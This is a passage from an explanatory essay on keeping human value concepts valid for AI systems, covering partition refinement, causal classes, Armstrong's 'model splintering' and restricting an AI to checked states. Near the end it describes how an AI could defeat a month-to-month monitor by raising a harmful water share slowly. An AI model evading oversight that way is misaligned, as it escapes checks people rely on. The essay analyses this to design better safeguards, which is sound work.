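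The coarse models are also models of tasks, such as working out who received a mango, not of human values. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that researchers usually have to specify the whole coarse model before they can test it. The model for the gift task takes two lines, and everyone agrees on the right answer however strange the names are, but nobody has written down a comparable model of human values.

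## Can the human model be refined, or the AI kept to familiar states?

People may not need a complete model of their values before an AI acts, because they could repair the model whenever the AI finds a state where it fails. *Refinement* does this by splitting a human category until the members of each part have the same consequences. *Restriction* leaves the human's model unchanged and keeps the AI to states where somebody has checked the model.

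### Splitting categories

Computer scientists have a standard method for refinement, called *partition refinement*. A *partition* sorts the detailed states into separate groups, or *blocks*. For a Markov chain, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the human's categories as the blocks, and put them all on a list.
2. Take a block C off the list and work out each detailed state's total probability of moving into C at the next step.
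3. If the members of a block have different probabilities, split the block into groups that share the same probability. Put the new groups on the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

*Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) describes this way of splitting blocks by their probabilities. The procedure always stops because a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times, as *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021) explains for a similar version. The result is the coarsest strongly lumpable partition that keeps all the human's distinctions.

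*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted the method to systems in which an agent chooses actions. Two states stay in the same group only if they match under every action, so if an AI gains new actions, some groups may have to be split again.

In the water example, refinement splits "clean" into "clean and safe" (kind 1) and "clean-looking and harmful" (kind 2). Every context now has a counterpart in the human's model, so the human's model is a uniform transformation of the AI's, even when "supply kind 2" is an allowed intervention. Because the AI distinguishes only three kinds of water, the human's model is now as detailed as the AI's. But if the AI distinguished a thousand kinds, and all the dirty ones were harmful, the same three categories would be enough.

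Splitting one category can force another to split. Suppose people class wells as working or dry, and one working well yields kind 1 while another yields kind 2. Once "clean" is split into these two kinds, the wells have different consequences, so "working well" has to be split too.

Refinement works less well on the three-state chain. States 1 and 2, which make up A, move to B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, so refinement separates them and leaves three categories for three states. Grouping states 1 and 3 fails too, because they move to state 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Grouping states 2 and 3 fails because they move to state 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The only abstraction left is the useless one that merges all three states. In a chain of a thousand states with randomly drawn probabilities, refining two categories will almost certainly also leave one category per state.

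*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) gives an algorithm that tolerates small differences, splitting a block only until its members differ by at most a chosen amount ε. However, it compares the probabilities of entering each state rather than leaving it, which gives the opposite result for the three-state chain. States 1 and 2 each receive 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 from the states in A and 0.3 from B, so the algorithm keeps them together even if ε is zero.

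A passes this test because the chain is weakly lumpable, but the coarse model will still be wrong if an agent keeps resetting A to state 2. Comparing departures guarantees that the coarse model is correct for every starting distribution, while comparing arrivals guarantees this only for a particular mix of states. The choice of refinement algorithm therefore determines which guarantee the coarse model has.

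### Categories built from consequences

Partition refinement starts from categories that people already have. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, instead build categories from causes and effects alone. In their setting, an input I affects an output J, and a hidden background variable H may affect both. They write man(i) for forcing the input to the value i. Two inputs belong to the same *causal class* if forcing either one gives every output the same probability:

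**P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂))  for every output j**

Similarly, two outputs share a class if every forced input makes one as likely as the other. Chalupka and colleagues prove that these classes are the coarsest description that loses no information about the effect of I on J.

A simulated experiment tested the idea with pictures and 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the picture made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons sometimes fired in a rhythm of their own, regardless of the picture. The algorithm grouped 10,000 pictures by their effects and the recordings by their causes, then merged groups that behaved alike. It recovered the four classes of picture (either bar, both or neither) and the four matching classes of response. It also ignored the unrelated rhythm,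 which would have misled a method that only grouped similar recordings.

If health is the only output in the water example, kinds 2 and 3 have the same effect and form one causal class, "harmful". This is the state map that counts kind 2 as dirty. It is simpler than the refined categories, but it discards the difference between clear and murky water, which matters to a photographer. Causal classes would also merge spring water with a perfect copy. Unlike refinement, which preserves every distinction people started with, they keep only those that affect the outputs somebody chose to include.

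Causal classes also depend on the distribution of the hidden background. Suppose kind 1 harms only people with one allergy, kind 2 harms only people with another, and the two allergies are equally common. The two kinds then share a causal class even though they violate the abstract invariance condition. If an AI made one of the allergies more common, they would no longer share a class. A uniform model would have to compare the kinds separately in each context, which can only split the classes further.

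People may not need to experiment on every input to find the classes. Chalupka and colleagues prove that inputs which look alike in observational data almost always have the same causal effects, so people can group the inputs by observation and then experiment on one member of each group. But a kind of water that has never occurred belongs to no observed group, so people have to either test it or trust the AI's prediction.

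Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that causal classes may be only slightly coarser than the original detail, or no coarser. They also leave open what happens when the measurements group together states from different classes. An AI has this problem if its instruments register a harmful fourth kind of water as kind 1, and no refinement of the human's categories can separate the two kinds.

Rosas and colleagues extend the idea to processes in time by grouping detailed histories that lead to the same predictions for a chosen coarse variable. If the variable is the temperature of a gas whose molecules move deterministically, two molecular states belong to the same group only if they produce the same temperature at every later time. Presumably few pairs do, so refinement would threaten the concept of temperature as uniformity did.

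### What is a new category worth?

Even a perfect split leaves people with a category they have never valued. Suppose their utility for clean water was an average over the kinds they had met:

**U(clean) = (1 − q) × U(clean and safe) + q × U(clean-looking and harmful)**

If kind 2 made up 1% of clean water and U(clean and safe) is 1, a measured value of 0.99 for clean water implies that harmful water is worth 0. But if that measurement could be off by up to 0.01 either way, the value of harmful water could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If kind 2 had never occurred, q would be zero, and the old utility would place no limit on the new one.

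Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. In *18* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he defined it as what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop working. Cases range from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new theory of physics. Sometimes an old concept leads to several new ones. For example, "it feels hot today" led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how people feel heat.

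Armstrong's example of splintering in an AI uses pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". The AI then learns to change the words. Its reward could now refer to the expression or to the text, and the training labels fit both. Armstrong's group published a benchmark in which the AI has to detect this ambiguity and produce several candidate goals.

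Unlabelled data can help find the candidates. If the training pictures show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one, a classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of individual curves. Adding many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one would show that the two digits are separate features, but not which one the designers cared about. Similarly, the AI's knowledge of water shows that "clean" has split into parts, but it doesn't determine what people should want from them.

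Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes research on AIs that extend values across such splits themselves. He divides the task into three parts:

- recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values
- working out which features should decide the matter
- reaching a good decision, then criticising and improving it, partly with outside feedback

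He argues that this is harder than learning new facts, because scientists can discard a concept that no longer works, as they did with vitalism. An AI told to prevent human suffering can't discard the concept of suffering, so it has to extend it. With unlimited observation and computation, an AI could learn all the facts, but it would still face moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

Several extensions may be acceptable, and Armstrong suggested on AXRP that an AI could combine them cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of their utilities. This favours outcomes that do reasonably well on every candidate. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates are direct opposites. If someone has always wanted a high bank balance, their past behaviour fits both wanting it high forever and wanting it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then low.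 If an outcome has utility x under one candidate and 1 − x under the other, the sum log x + log(1 − x) is greatest at x = ½, which is far from the best outcome under either candidate.

Armstrong replied that cautious combination was only a placeholder for a full method, and that an AI should ignore a reversal for which it has no evidence. This is a good answer about the blockchain, whose length has nothing to do with why people want money. It helps less with the splits that refinement finds, because their consequences differ. It also doesn't settle the case of the copy of spring water, where people disagree about whether origin is relevant. Armstrong accepted that telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones relies on human judgement.

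He also pointed to successes, such as the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This took well over a century of political conflict. The people who made it happen could argue with one another throughout, but an AI that opens a plant next month would need an answer sooner.

There is still little evidence for the proposal. Armstrong mentions an algorithm that learned to separate tanks from dark skies in pictures where the two had always appeared together, but that is far simpler than deciding what counts as suffering. He accepts that grouping so many problems together is a judgement call that can be tested only by trying it. He also expects the research to make AIs more capable, because working out how to extend values involves learning how the world works. He proposes doing it early, while models are weaker and easier to control, but that argument weakens as models improve.

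### Keeping the AI to checked states

Some value judgements can wait if nobody creates the states that require them. When Armstrong discussed human rights on the AXRP podcast, he imagined Neanderthals or highly intelligent chimpanzees living among us. He said people could widen the boundary of "human" to include such cases or choose not to create them.

Restriction turns that choice into a rule for the AI. Let R be the set of cases, each consisting of a context and an action, in which somebody has checked that the human's model gives the right coarse outcome. The AI may take an action without asking only if

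**Pr_L(the case is outside R) ≤ δ**

If the AI's probabilities are right, the human's model is wrong about any such action with probability at most δ. This limit applies to each action separately, so a thousand actions with δ = 0.1% could lead to one unchecked case on average. A quantilizer instead limits how much more likely a case can become, without ruling out any case that people might have caused.

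People have to describe R in the AI's variables, because human categories hide the novelty. If kind 2 used to turn up in one glass in ten million, a monitor that reads the AI's variables registers something extremely rare when the plant opens, but a monitor that reads only human categories registers clean water, which makes up 90% of the supply. Even a monitor that reads the AI's variables must check proportions as well as individual states, because a plant that only changes the mix of kinds within clean water creates no new state.

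A detailed monitor also flags too many cases, because almost every case is new in some respect. When Filan asked whether model splintering happens constantly, Armstrong agreed that it does. Suppose a monitor tracks 100 independent features, each with an unusual value in 1% of cases. The chance that at least one is unusual is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI that made a thousand decisions a day and asked about every unusual one would ask more than 600 questions daily.

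The AI could refine the human model with fewer questions by asking only when its own model predicts that members of one human category will have different consequences. It would then ask about kind 2 but not about the length of the blockchain. But it would miss the copy of spring water and the device that fakes a smile, because each has the same effects as the real thing on everything the human's model includes. To catch these cases, the AI could ask whenever its candidate goals rank the available actions differently, but this works only if one of the candidates includes what people care about.

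A good question also has to describe the new state in terms people can understand. If the controller of the unevenly heated building asks whether it may keep the average at 20 °C, people will say yes, but they may say no if it tells them that one side will be at 35 °C and the other at 5 °C. To ask the second question, the AI has to know which detail matters, which is part of what it was trying to find out. If the state is unlike anything people have experienced, even an honest and complete description may not let them imagine living in it, in which case their answer would add little to what the AI already knew.

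Restricting the AI to checked states also gives up benefits. The rule would have blocked kind 2 even if it had turned out to be a cure, because every new medicine is an unchecked state at first. People can extend R through trials, as they already do with drugs, but they lose the benefits they would have had during the trials.

Slow change can defeat the rule even when the AI asks about every large step. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if the share of kind 2 in the water grows by more than one percentage point from one month to the next. An AI could raise that share from 1% to 90% in 89 months without setting off the alarm. If kind 2 again makes half of its drinkers ill and kind 1 only 1%, the illness rate would rise by less than half a percentage point a month but end about thirty times as high. Comparing every month with the original supply would catch this. However, a fixed baseline becomes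 outdated as the world changes for other reasons, so the AI would have to ask more and more questions about changes it didn't cause.

A cautious AI also can't guarantee that the world stays familiar, because a natural source may start to deliver kind 2, or somebody else may build the plant. The AI then has no option that keeps everyone inside R, and it may have to act before people can answer.

### Refinement and restriction compared

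| | Refinement | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The human's equations hold in every context of the AI's model, for all listed interventions, if the splits compare effects context by context | The human's model errs with probability at most δ for each action the AI takes without asking |
| What people must know | What the AI's model predicts for each detailed state, and what each new category is worth | Where the human's model has passed its checks, and how likely an action is to lead outside that region |
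| What they lose | A simple model, and in the worst case any abstraction at all | The benefits of unchecked states, and the time spent on questions and trials |

Both guarantees depend on the AI's model. If it has no variable for pipes, refinement can't find a category that depends on them, and a monitor won't detect a change from iron to plastic. A restriction on the AI's actions can still help. If the AI may give only kinds of orders that people have given before, and nobody has ever ordered plastic pipes, the pipes will stay iron even though the AI doesn't understand why they matter.

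The two approaches can be combined. An AI could stop before it opens the plant, use refinement to explain how kind 2 differs from other clean water, and wait while people decide how much they value the new category. Once they have decided and checked the refined model, they can add kind 2 to R. This is practical when a few splits are enough, as in the water example.

The three-state chain has no useful set of categories to present to people. But its coarse model works as long as nobody chooses between states 1 and 2, so a restriction could forbid the AI to make that choice. The corresponding rule for the heated building would be to keep the air mixed. Such a rule preserves a simple concept by giving up some control over the details, and in the building it would raise the heating bill.
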